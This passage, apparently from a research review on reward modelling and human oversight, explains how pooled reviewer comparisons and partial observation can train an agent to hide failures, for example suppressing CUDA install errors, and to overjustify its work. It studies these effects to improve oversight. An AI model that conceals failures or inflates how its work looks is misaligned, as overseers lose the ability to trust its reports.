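Later studies on other tasks found much smaller gains. Xu and colleagues scored 69.3% when they combined human and AI answers by confidence, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including unsafe plans by AI agents and deceptive answers. The human majority was right on 62.5% of the items and the AI model Sonnet on 65.3%. The majority was right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7%, so always choosing the correct one when they disagreed would give 78.0%. In 260 tests of rules for choosing between human and AI answers, even the best rule in each test averaged 0.3 points worse than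 the better source alone.

It is hard to know which source to believe in a given case. In Shi and colleagues' data, a correct answer from Sonnet had higher stated confidence than an incorrect one 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For people, with confidence measured by agreement among the raters, the figure was 64%. Google DeepMind's fact-checker had fairly accurate confidence, and people did clearly better than the fact-checker where its confidence was low. Sending uncertain cases to people gains little unless the model's confidence is accurate and people do better where it is low.

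Showing people the AI's suggestions can also make their verdicts less useful by removing the ways they differ from the AI's. When Shi and colleagues gave raters up to three possible answers from Sonnet, accuracy on the items that Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. On detailed unsafe plans by AI agents, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2%. The raters who saw suggestions and those who didn't were separate groups that weren't randomly assigned, so some of the drop may come from differences between the groups. None of these three studies recruited specialists, so they don't show how much a database engineer, for example, could add to an AI reviewer.

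### When to defer to the specialist

Deferring makes the most sense when the question is factual and the other reviewers have no way to answer it. When only the database administrator knows that the billing system still reads from the "archive" table, ten approvals from other people are no reason to doubt her. Random selection worked poorly in the walking-robot simulation because most of the answers came from teachers who knew little about the question.

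Confidence is a poor way to identify the specialist. In the election forecasts described earlier, self-described experts did worse than the whole group, while people who scored well on a politics quiz did better. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), AI judges repeated comparisons that medical specialists had made of answers to doctors' questions. The AI judges mostly agreed with the specialists about which system was best, but not about the order of the others, and they reported more extreme differences. A rule that follows the most confident reviewer would favour such judges even when they are wrong. Specialists can also be too sure of themselves, partly because people who know a subject well can be quick to see what they expect.

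Qualified specialists may disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, three psychiatrists used the same rubric to rate 360 AI responses about mental health. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where mistakes matter most, and least about ADHD. Interviews suggested that each had a coherent clinical philosophy, and that they differed on, for example, how directive an AI should be. A company that deferred to only one of them would adopt that person's philosophy without knowing that the other two would object.

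Expertise may also vary with the exact question. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of AI emotional support, two experts agreed well on how much a response soothed the user (kappa 0.80) but less well on how much it endorsed the user's view (0.40). The second figure is very uncertain because it is based on only 60 responses, but it is a reason to check agreement on each question separately before relying on a single expert.

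Specialists may also have different standards from the people affected. Jain and colleagues argue that humans are "definitionally more accurate" than AI about human preferences. In an online discussion of the work, a commenter objected that people give different answers in different contexts and sometimes contradict themselves. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues replied that people are the source of information about human values, even if that information is hard to get, and suggested giving them time to deliberate. The commenter also argued that a good enough AI could predict a human committee's decision, so the committee would not have to meet. The researchers replied that people would still have to check the predictions.

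A similar argument applies to specialists. The administrator knows better than the customers whether their orders can be recovered, but she has no special authority on how much the loss matters to them. The team can ask her what the deletion did, explain her answer to the customers, and then ask them how serious the loss is. The customers need her answer first because they can't judge the loss without knowing that three weeks of orders are gone.

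## What does a reward model learn from a mixture of unequal views?

Developers who train a reward model often don't combine verdicts as a separate step. *Beyond the Binary* (2024) notes that, by convention, one annotator judges each pair of outputs, so no pair has several votes to count. Instead, training on the pooled comparisons acts as the aggregation rule. It searches for the one set of scores that best fits all the annotators' choices, and where those choices conflict, the scores are a compromise.

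### Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if developers fit Bradley-Terry scores to comparisons with hidden context, the scores rank the options in order of their Borda counts. An option's *Borda count*, named after a voting rule, is its average chance of beating another option, taken over all the reviewers and all the other options. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model flexible enough to give each option any score. It still holds if training includes a penalty on large scores, which developers often add to keep scores from growing without limit.

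The proof follows from what it means to fit the data best. At the best fit, no small change to any one score can make the recorded choices more probable. Without the penalty, this condition says that for every option a,

sum over b of the predicted P(a preferred to b) = sum over b of the observed share preferring a to b.

The fitted model matches each option's observed average win rate, even when it is wrong about particular pairs. Of any two options, the one with the higher score also has the higher predicted average win rate, because it has a better predicted chance against every third option and is predicted to win more than half of their direct comparisons. Since the predicted averages equal the observed ones, ranking by score is the same as ranking by Borda count.

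### Rewarding an agent for hiding a failure

Suppose an agent fails at part of a task. It could report the failure (A), hide it (B), or do nothing (C). Suppose also that 70% of reviewers read only the final message and the other 30% read the log. Given two options, each reviewer picks the one they value more.

| Option | Value to message readers | Value to log readers | Borda count | Average value |
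|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: reports the failure | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.8 |
| B: hides the failure | 1 | −5 | 0.70 | −0.8 |
| C: does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |

A beats B 30% of the time and always beats C, so its average win rate is 65%. B beats each of the others 70% of the time, so its average win rate is 70%. B therefore gets the highest reward, although its average value is the lowest of the three. Lang and colleagues study when training on such rewards produces deceptive behaviour.

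The best-fitting scores are about 1.66 for A, 1.82 for B and 0 for C. Under these scores, reviewers would prefer B to A 54% of the time (the true figure is 70%), B to C 86% (70%) and A to C 84% (100%). Each option's average win rate is still correct, as the proof shows it must be.

B scores higher than A only when message readers make up more than two thirds of the reviewers. At 65%, A scores 0.675 and B scores 0.65. A company that recruited a few more users as reviewers could therefore start rewarding its agent for hiding failures, even if no reviewer changed their mind.

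The result also depends on which options the reviewers compare. If the comparisons included a second way of doing nothing, A would beat both, its Borda count would rise to 0.77, and it would win with the original reviewers. Adding a second, slightly clumsier way of hiding the failure would help B instead, because B would beat it every time. B would then need only half the reviewers to be message readers to win. In practice the options usually come from the AI system itself, so the kinds of options it tends to produce affect the result.

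Reviewers can also exploit the rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. With 60% message readers, A wins by 0.70 to 0.60. But if the message readers falsely claimed to prefer C to A, A's count would fall to 0.40 and B would win.

### Why the rewards differ from average utility

Borda count uses only each reviewer's ranking of the options, so the log readers' −5 for B has the same effect as −0.1 would. If the team could average the values instead, B would win only when more than 97% of reviewers were message readers.

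A better fitting method wouldn't solve this, because the choices don't show how strongly reviewers prefer one option to another. If message readers valued B at 10 instead of 1, they would make the same choices, but B's average value would be 5.5, the highest of the three. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the average utilities from comparisons alone. The team could ask for numerical ratings instead, since a model fitted to ratings by least squares learns their average. But reviewers would have to use the scale in the same way, and those with extreme opinions would have more influence. The average would also still include a message reader's 1 for B as a valid rating.

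Hidden context does no harm if it only adds random noise to each option, independently and with the same reasonably behaved distribution, because the Borda ranking then matches the average-utility ranking. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) describes a similar assumption behind the usual use of the Bradley-Terry formula, that annotators' biases are independent and equally spread out. Careless reviewers might roughly fit this description, but message readers don't, because they all overvalue the same option for the same reason.

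### Majority labels, vote shares and other choices

If several people judge each pair, the team has to decide what to train on. Suppose three message readers and two log readers judge every pair of the options A, B and C.

| Training label | B preferred to A | B preferred to C | A preferred to C | Ranking learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 100% | 100% | 100% | B, A, C |
| Vote share, or one row per verdict | 60% | 60% | 100% | A, B, C |
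| Dawid-Skene probability | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | B, A, C |
| Reviewer's view as an input, set to "log" | 0% | 0% | 100% | A, C, B |

A majority label, or *hard label*, discards the two dissenting votes. A *soft label* keeps the vote share, so the model learns that 60% of the reviewers preferred B to A. Keeping the vote shares is enough for A to win here, but it wouldn't be if 70% of the reviewers were message readers. As in the 100-action example, the Dawid-Skene model's labels match the message readers' verdicts. It labels the disputed pairs with near certainty, which removes the advantage of keeping the vote shares.

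Training on one row per verdict gives the same total loss as training on soft labels, except that pairs with more verdicts count for more. The results can still differ. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) found that training on individual votes worked better than soft labels on an image-labelling task when each image had few votes, and equally well when the full distribution of votes was available.

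*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for soft labels because the vote distribution estimates how people judge an item far better than a single vote does. That argument is convincing when everyone sees the same item. When reviewers have unequal views, a 60% vote share also reflects how many of them the team assigned to read the log.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) has the most direct comparison of hard and soft labels for reward models. Its reward models were trained on datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair. The table shows results for two datasets on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and on a separate test of agreement with human preferences. The last column is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better.

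| Dataset and label | RewardBench accuracy | Human-preference accuracy | Human-preference error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, soft | 71.7% | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| MultiPref, majority | 75.9% | 57.1% | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3, soft | 79.4% | 60.9% | 0.267 |
| HelpSteer3, majority | 77.7% | 60.3% | 0.285 |

Neither majority nor soft labels always produced the more accurate reward model, but soft labels gave better probability estimates of human preferences. Fang and colleagues then used the MultiPref reward models to train a small chatbot and measured its quality with another reward model instead of human judges. With majority labels, the chatbot's quality soon fell as it learned to exploit flaws in the reward model. With soft labels, its quality held up better. RewardBench accuracy was a poor guide to how well the reward models would work in training, since the majority-label model had scored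 higher.

Results in text classification are also mixed. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), a model trained on soft labels found 70.6% of the arguments in which a premise or conclusion was only implied, compared with 60.8% for one trained on majority labels, but the models' training objectives also differed. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found no significant benefit from soft labels on social media posts where annotators disagreed about hateful or offensive language. A model with a separate output for each annotator did worst on those posts, at 54.5% accuracy. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexist comments in Arabic, learning from soft or individual labels changed where a model agreed with annotators more than it changed the overall level of agreement.

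*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) points out that majority labels and soft labels are only two of the possible voting rules. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the vote share for each pair and choosing the rule afterwards. One rule ranks each option by how many others it beats in a majority vote. In the example, this rule would still choose B, because most reviewers prefer B to both of the others.

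### Weighting verdicts during training

Some methods estimate each annotator's reliability while training the AI system. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collective Preference Optimization*, do this much as the Dawid-Skene model does, but use the predictions of the system being trained to help judge which choices are correct. If the system gives a recorded choice probability p, and the annotator's estimated reliability is η, the probability that the choice is correct is

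w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)).

The method trains towards the recorded choice with weight w and towards the opposite choice with weight 1 − w.

They tested this on MultiPref, a dataset with 227 annotators, using *direct preference optimization*, which trains a system on comparisons without a separate reward model. Reliability weights raised the trained systems' win rates against a reference model by 2.4 to 5.1 percentage points, according to an AI judge. On another dataset, which didn't identify the annotators, the gain was up to 7 points but depended heavily on the starting value for reliability. Adjusted for answer length, the win rate was 35.5% with the best starting value, about 31% with the three others tried, and 28.5% with the ordinary method.

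The formula could make matters worse when a minority has the better view. Suppose the system has already learned to give B a 90% chance of beating A, and a log reader with an estimated reliability of 0.8 chooses A. Then w is 0.31, so the method treats the log reader's choice as a probable mistake and trains the system mostly towards B. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could give wrong labels high confidence. Huang, Zong and colleagues, in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, also estimate reliability and prioritise comparisons on which annotators agree. When reviewers have unequal views, this would favour comparisons where everyone lacked the same document.

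### Giving the model the reviewer's view

If the team has recorded what each reviewer saw, it can attach a tag such as "message" or "log" to each comparison. The reward model then learns how reviewers with each view choose, and the team sets the tag to "log" when it scores new behaviour. In the example, A wins even if few reviewers saw the log, as long as they judge enough comparisons for the model to learn their preferences. The reward model also needs the log as input, because it can't distinguish a hidden failure from a real success using only the final message.

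Nobody has directly tested this option with reviewers who read different documents, but *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the information annotators have affects the reward model. The starting model averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks. Adding comparisons from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised this to 71.4. The score was 72.1 when annotators also had a description of the task and guidelines for judging it, and 74.2 when they could also use search engines and other AI tools. The same people labelled three similar sets of comparisons, which had produced models within 0.6 points of one another before the new labelling. The first, 0.4-point gain could therefore be chance, but the last gain is much larger.

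Without tags, the team may not be able to tell which groups of reviewers exist. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices can't in general identify hidden types of annotator, and that doing so requires rankings of at least three responses. For example, if half the reviewers rank the options A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B.

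The usual accuracy test can also hide the problem. If the test comparisons come from the same mix of 70% message readers and 30% log readers, a reward model that ranks the options B, A, C matches 80% of them, while one that ranks them A, C, B, as every log reader would, matches only 53%. The team therefore needs test comparisons from people who read the log.

### Learning a range of scores

*Distributional preference learning*, which Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, gives each option a range of possible scores instead of one. The simpler version uses a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

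P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Another version, called categorical, learns the probability of each of ten evenly spaced scores.

In the example with 70% message readers, the first version can match the win rates almost exactly with means of 0.1 for A, 5.3 for B and 0 for C, and standard deviations of 0.01, 10 and 0.01. B has the highest mean, but its wide spread is a sign that something outside the data affects how people judge it. To be risk-averse, the team can rank options by a low percentile of their scores. The tenth percentile is about 0.09 for A and −7.5 for B, so A wins.

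Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on comparisons of chatbot responses. Annotators chose the more helpful response in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half, and the reward models' input didn't include which standard the annotator had used. The original prompts often revealed the standard, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite one. They then measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on 187 *jailbreak* prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving.

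| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, mean score | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, first percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, mean score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
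| Categorical, first percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came entirely from risk aversion. When answers were ranked by mean score, both distributional models picked harmful answers more often than the ordinary model did. The best version cut harmful choices from 47 to 25 out of 187 and lost two percentage points of accuracy on helpfulness.

The method also detected that the data mixed two standards. The responses explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for both together. A team could use this measure to check for hidden context before training an agent, although a low share doesn't show whether the cause is a missing document or a difference in standards.

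Risk aversion helps with jailbreaks because the dissenting judgments come from reviewers who object to harm. In the case of the deleted table, it would favour the verdict of the engineer, who objected because she hadn't seen the ticket. A low percentile reflects the judgments of the most pessimistic reviewers, who may not be the best informed.

Pairwise data also makes the spread hard to estimate. The formula uses only the sum σ(a)² + σ(b)², so we can't tell from one pair's win rate which response people disagreed about. Many datasets have only two responses per prompt. Fang and colleagues add two rough labels for each response, showing whether its quality is above a low threshold and whether it is above a high one. If 84% of judgments of a response put it above 0 and 50% put it above 1, its mean and standard deviation are both 1.

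With these labels, accuracy on RewardBench was between 78.4% and 82.1% for MultiPref, compared with 73.2% for the normal-distribution model without them. But other AI models supplied the labels, so the gain may come partly from those models' judgment of quality. On human preferences, one of the new versions scored 58.2%, while an ordinary model with soft labels scored 59.3%.

### Learning several reward functions

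Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, object that a separate range of scores for each step does not record who holds which preference. Suppose an agent's run has two steps, and each step is worth 1 to one group and −1 to the other. If the same group likes both steps, the run is worth 2 to that group and −2 to the other. If each group likes a different step, the run is worth 0 to both. In both cases, the range for each step is −1 to 1.

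They instead learn a set of reward functions, each of which should suit some group. A reward function is *Pareto-optimal* if no other reward function satisfies all the same comparisons plus at least one more. They prove that if people choose without error, the best policy for each hidden group is Pareto-optimal.

The method starts with many random candidates. It puts the recorded comparisons in random order and keeps only the candidates that satisfy the first comparison, then the second, and so on, skipping any comparison that would eliminate them all. It repeats this with new orders, makes small random changes to the selected candidates, and runs the process again on the results. Different orders favour different groups, so the method can preserve a minority's preferences without knowing who belongs to it.

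In a simulated maze where two groups preferred different doors, the method found a policy for each group, while the comparison method found a policy for only one. On the jailbreak test, the method's average scores ranked the harmful answer higher 17.6% of the time, compared with 25.1% for the ordinary reward model. Using the tenth percentile instead of the average lowered the method's rate to 15.0%, slightly worse than the best distributional model.

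Some Pareto-optimal reward functions, however, don't belong to any real group. In the example with options A, B and C, four rankings are Pareto-optimal. Message readers hold B, A, C and log readers hold A, C, B, but nobody holds A, B, C or C, B, A. If one reviewer preferred C to A by mistake, all six possible rankings would be Pareto-optimal.

The team therefore still has to choose a function from the set. In one simulation, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues chose one for each group using that group's comparisons, equal in number to 2% of the training data. A company could do the same with a small set of comparisons from people known to have read the log.

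### Accounting for unreliable feedback

A team can also change the Bradley-Terry formula to allow for what a reviewer doesn't know. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, proposes adjusting it for how closely an annotator's feedback is expected to match their true preferences, given their knowledge and judgment. In a test where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the resulting models put more weight on qualities such as factual accuracy than models trained with existing methods did.

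*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes a version of the adjustment that gives each annotator one reliability number, like Daniels-Koch and Freedman's β but the same for every comparison. A single number suits a careless reviewer, but a message reader may be careful and still prefer B. Suppose seven message readers prefer B to A and three log readers prefer A to B. If the log readers have a reliability of 1, B still gets the higher score unless the message readers' reliability is below 3/7, or about 0.43. Lowering it for every comparison would also discount the message readers' choice between A and C, which is sound, so the team should lower it only for comparisons where the log matters.

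*Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* proposes interpreting feedback according to what the evaluator believed had happened. A message reader who chooses B over A believes that the agent succeeded in B and admitted failing in A. Their choice is good evidence that successes deserve more reward than admitted failures, as long as the team doesn't apply it to a run that actually failed. This requires knowing what the reviewer believed, and the paper finds that some ambiguity can remain even with a model of those beliefs.

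## What does an AI system learn to do when its reviewers miss part of its behaviour?

An agent in training can raise its score by doing better work or by making its work look better to the reviewers. The two differ most when the reviewers see only part of what it did. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* describes a 2017 case in which developers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. Evaluators watched a video of each attempt and sometimes gave good feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they thought the hand was holding it.

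### Scoring what the reviewer believes happened

Lang and colleagues model a reviewer who knows that they see only part of a run. The reviewer considers every run that could have produced what they saw, gives each one a probability, and averages their values:

apparent value = Σ B(r | o) × V(r).

Here o is what the reviewer saw, V(r) is the value of a possible run r to the reviewer, and B(r | o) is the probability the reviewer gives r after seeing o. The reviewer compares runs by the usual Bradley-Terry formula, with apparent values in place of true ones.

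Ordinary RLHF assumes the reviewer saw everything. With enough comparisons, the reward model therefore learns the apparent values, and training pushes the agent towards behaviour with the highest average apparent value. This result assumes that a given run always looks the same to the reviewer. It also applies to direct preference optimization, which fits the same reviewer choices.

The reviewer in the model, unlike a real one, never gets tired and weighs every possibility. Lang and colleagues therefore expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice.

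If the reviewer also knew exactly how the current agent behaves and reasoned perfectly, the problem would disappear. They would know how often a silent log means a failure, so the average apparent value would equal the average true value. But reviewers usually form their expectations from earlier versions of the agent, and the reward model still reflects those expectations after training changes the agent.

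### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A reviewer can overestimate some runs and underestimate others. Averaged over all of an agent's runs,

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation.

Lang and colleagues use these quantities to define two kinds of bad behaviour, each relative to some reference behaviour:

- *Deceptive inflation* means that the agent's runs have a higher average overestimation and a higher apparent value.
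- *Overjustification* means that the agent's runs have a lower average underestimation but a lower true value.

The first definition doesn't require any intention to deceive. It is enough that training systematically produces false beliefs because they raise the score.

Overjustification is less obviously bad, because the reviewer ends up better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student spending all of a weekly one-hour meeting explaining last week's work to an adviser. The adviser learns more about that work, but the student could have explained it in 15 minutes and used the rest of the time to discuss what to do next.

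The paper's main theorem compares the truly best behaviour with the behaviour that looks best. If neither is best by the other standard, the behaviour that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. This is because it has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the truly best behaviour, so its apparent value minus its true value is larger. By the equation above, that requires more overestimation or less underestimation.

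The theorem doesn't establish how much true value the agent loses, which could be very little. It also describes a fully optimised agent, which real training doesn't produce.

### Two installation tasks

In Lang and colleagues' first example, an agent installs a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for computing on graphics cards. Installing the driver is worth 1 point, and installing CUDA is worth another 10. A failed attempt subtracts 5 points, or 6 if the agent has hidden the error message. The reviewer reads a log of the commands' output. In that log, a success looks the same whether or not the agent hides errors, and a hidden failure looks the same as not trying.

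Suppose the attempt succeeds half the time, and a reviewer who reads nothing about CUDA thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent hid a failure.

| After installing the driver | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA, with errors logged | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA, with errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 |

Training selects the third behaviour, deceptive inflation, because it looks better to the reviewer than the honest attempt. The reviewer overestimates it by 1.5 on average. Ordinary caution isn't enough to prevent this, because a silent log looks better than a visible failure unless the reviewer is more than five-sixths sure that silence means a hidden failure.

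More suspicion can cause the opposite problem, called overjustification. If installing CUDA succeeds only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after installing the driver. But a reviewer who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure values stopping at −4.4. The same reviewer correctly values trying CUDA with errors logged at −2.5, so the agent learns to make an attempt that will probably fail, only to show that it isn't hiding anything.

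No level of suspicion would make the agent stop as long as an attempt has some chance of success, because an attempt with hidden errors looks exactly like stopping if it fails and much better if it succeeds.

In the second example, the agent installs Python, worth 1 point, and can then try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work, worth 5. A failed attempt subtracts 1 point. The normal installer prints only errors, so a success looks the same as not trying. The agent can instead choose a detailed log that proves the installation worked, but this subtracts 1 point because the reviewer dislikes reading it. If the installation has a 50% chance of success, trying it with the normal installer is best, with an average value of 3 points.

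This time, the result depends on how strongly the reviewer believes that no output means success. If they are 90% sure, the agent learns to stop after installing Python and let them assume that NumPy is installed too. If they are only 10% sure, it learns to produce the detailed log. It never learns to use the normal installer, which prints nothing when it succeeds and an error when it fails, so skipping NumPy always looks better to the reviewer.

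These examples are deliberately small, but agents also mislead real reviewers. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* cites experiments in which language models trained with RLHF led people with limited time or competence to overrate answers and programs.

### When the team knows what the reviewer believes

Part of the problem is that ordinary training treats the reviewer as having seen everything. A team that knew what the reviewer saw and believed could instead look for true values that would explain the reviewer's choices, given those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tested this on the two installation tasks with a simulated reviewer whose beliefs they knew exactly. The numbers in brackets are true values, worked out from the payoffs.

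| Task | Reviewer's belief about a silent log | Best behaviour | Ordinary training | With beliefs modelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, succeeds 50% of the time | 50% sure of a hidden failure | Try, errors logged (3.5) | Try, errors hidden (3) | Try, errors hidden (3) |
| CUDA, succeeds 10% of the time | 90% sure of a hidden failure | Stop (1) | Try, errors logged (−2.5) | Stop (1) |
| NumPy, succeeds 50% of the time | 90% sure of a success | Normal installer (3) | Stop (1) | Normal installer (3) |
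| NumPy, succeeds 50% of the time | 10% sure of a success | Normal installer (3) | Detailed log (2.5) | Normal installer (3) |

Ordinary training failed in all four cases, and modelling the reviewer's beliefs fixed three of them. All ten training runs gave the same result in each case.

The first case failed because the reviewer's choices don't contain enough information. A successful CUDA installation looks the same whether or not the agent hid errors, so we can learn only an average of the values of the two kinds of success from the choices, however many we collect. If the reviewer thinks the two are equally likely and both are really worth 10, the choices would be the same as if a success were worth 8 with errors logged and 12 with errors hidden. With those alternative values, hiding errors would be the better behaviour, with a value of 4 against 2.5.

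Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty the *ambiguity*. Let D(r) be the difference between two sets of values for run r. The reviewer's choices can't distinguish the two sets if and only if

Σ B(r | o) × D(r) is the same number for every o.

The reviewer expects the same difference whatever they see, so it never affects a comparison. Only values that are sums of the rewards along a run matter, which rules out some differences.

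That restriction makes the NumPy task solvable. Stopping after Python looks the same as a silent success, but the team can work out the value of stopping from runs where nothing is hidden. Doing nothing is worth 0. Trying NumPy without Python always fails visibly and is worth −1, so a failure lowers the value by 1. Installing Python and then failing visibly is worth 0, so Python alone must be worth 1. If the reviewer is 90% sure that a silent log means success and values that log at 5.5, then 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × x = 5.5, where x is the value of a silent success. Solving for x gives 6, the correct value.

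The CUDA task with a 10% chance of success has the same kind of ambiguity as the failed case, and Lang and colleagues attribute its good result to luck. They give an example where some of the values that fit the choices lead to worse behaviour than ordinary training does. Modelling beliefs is therefore safe only if the ambiguity is absent or harmless. They prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

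### What a second view adds

The theory assumes a single reviewer with fixed values. Lang and colleagues say this assumption can fit cases where written rules guide people's choices. The theory doesn't cover several reviewers who saw different information. In that case, ordinary training would combine their apparent values by something like a Borda count.

The following extension is an inference from the same algebra and isn't in their paper. Suppose several reviewers share the same values but see different information, and the team knows each reviewer's beliefs. A difference in values then stays undetectable only if no reviewer's comparisons can reveal it. Adding a reviewer can therefore rule out some of the remaining possibilities, but it can't restore any that were already ruled out.

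In the CUDA task, suppose a second reviewer sees which commands the agent ran but not what they printed. She can tell whether the agent hid errors, but not whether the installation worked. If she thinks that half of all attempts succeed, she assigns a value of 3.5 to an attempt that logs errors and 3 to one that hides them. By the Bradley-Terry formula, she prefers the attempt that logs errors 62% of the time, compared with 18% under the rival values of 8 and 12. Her choices therefore distinguish between the two sets of values, which the log reader's choices could not do, even though she never learns whether any attempt succeeded.

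A second log reader with the same beliefs would add no information. One with different beliefs could help in theory, because her choices would reveal a different average of the same two values. But the team would need to know both readers' beliefs precisely, so this is much less dependable than a second document.

The team also has to store each verdict with the view it was based on, meaning the information that reviewer saw. Otherwise the log reader's choices are mixed with the command reader's, and the team can't tell whose beliefs to use when interpreting a choice. Lang and colleagues study a similar case, in which the training system has a record of what happened in each run but only the probability that the reviewer saw each possible view. The system can recover the separate choice rates if the averaging over views is reversible. Their simplest condition for this can't hold if there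 are more possible views than runs. The CUDA task has eight possible runs, which produce five different logs and six different lists of commands. Mixing the two reviewers' verdicts therefore gives eleven possible views for eight runs, so this condition can't guarantee that the rates are recoverable.

Even with good records, all the reviewers can miss some differences between runs. In the earlier example, in which a ticket says whether to delete a table and the log shows whether the agent did, neither document alone gives any evidence that the agent disobeyed. Reviewers who had only the ticket or only the log would therefore never prefer one run to another, and their choices would be the same if they wanted the agent to disobey. Someone has to read both documents for at least some of the runs.

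If the reviewers don't share values, the extension no longer works as stated. When the command reader dislikes an action that the log reader accepts, the team can't assume that the two would agree if they had seen the same information.

### Modelling beliefs about features

Nobody can write down the probability that a reviewer gives to every possible run of a real agent. In *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré assume instead that people think in terms of *features*, such as whether a program works or has a security hole. The reviewer's score is then

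score = Σ (believed strength of the feature) × (how much the reviewer values it).

The true value of the run has the same form but uses the actual strength of each feature. This version also applies to reviewers who see the whole program but don't understand it.

In one of the paper's examples, a reviewer judges pieces of code and never notices a security hole. The scores then don't show how the reviewer feels about security holes, and a reward function that treats them as good fits the scores perfectly. If the team adds one piece of code where the reviewer notices the hole, it can work out all the reward values.

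Suppose a reviewer gives 2 to a working program and −3 to a working program in which they notice a security hole. The hole therefore lowers the score by 5. If the reviewer gives another program 2 because they missed its security hole, the team can correct that score to −3. An ordinary reward model would learn from the uncorrected scores. If the reviewer missed four out of five holes, the model would learn that working programs with holes score 1 on average, so it would set the penalty for a hole at 1 instead of 5.

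More generally, the ambiguity disappears if the team can write the true features of every possible run as a weighted sum of combinations of features that the reviewer has believed they saw. The reviewer must therefore recognise every kind of harm at least some of the time. This is much easier than catching every case, but the team still has to know what the reviewer believed each time. In the example, it has to know that the reviewer missed the hole and didn't see it and decide it was harmless.

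The team doesn't need to know the exact list of features in the reviewer's head. Lang and Forré prove that another model will do if it can represent the same values and feedback and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from a large AI model in three steps:

1. Give the AI model only what the reviewer saw, and record its internal activity.
2. Find the weights on that activity that best predict the reviewer's feedback.
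3. Give the AI model the full record, and apply the same weights to score the run.

When reviewers lack documents, the method is close to ordinary RLHF. The main change is that, during training, the reward model receives only what the reviewer saw. Suppose a user approves a run because the message reports success, but the log shows a failure. A reward model trained with the log may learn to give such failures high scores. One trained with only the message can learn that the user prefers success, and might then give the run a low score when the log is added.

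When reviewers lack understanding of a document, the AI model would detect things in it that they miss. Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it in the first step. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal. A prompt may change what the model writes without changing the internal activity the method relies on.

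The paper is theoretical and tests none of this. Researchers would have to test whether weights learned from partial records still work on full ones, and whether an AI model's internal activity can stand in for what a person believes. Comparisons also give weaker guarantees than numerical scores because they determine scores only up to a constant. With the internal activity of real AI models, that constant can distort the values the team infers for full runs. Lang and Forré suggest starting with simulated reviewers whose beliefs are known.

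### Showing evaluators the outcome first

A team can also change what evaluators know before they judge. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies advice whose results aren't yet known when it is rated. A customer who has just talked to a shopping chatbot about buying a television can say whether the conversation was pleasant, but doesn't yet know whether the television will meet their needs. If developers train on ratings given at that point, a chatbot can score higher by raising false hopes.

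Liang and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows the evaluator a simulated outcome before they compare two conversations. An AI model simulates what happens after the user decides what to buy. The simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot said about the product. Liang and colleagues argue that mistakes in the simulation therefore don't give the chatbot an incentive to mislead the user.

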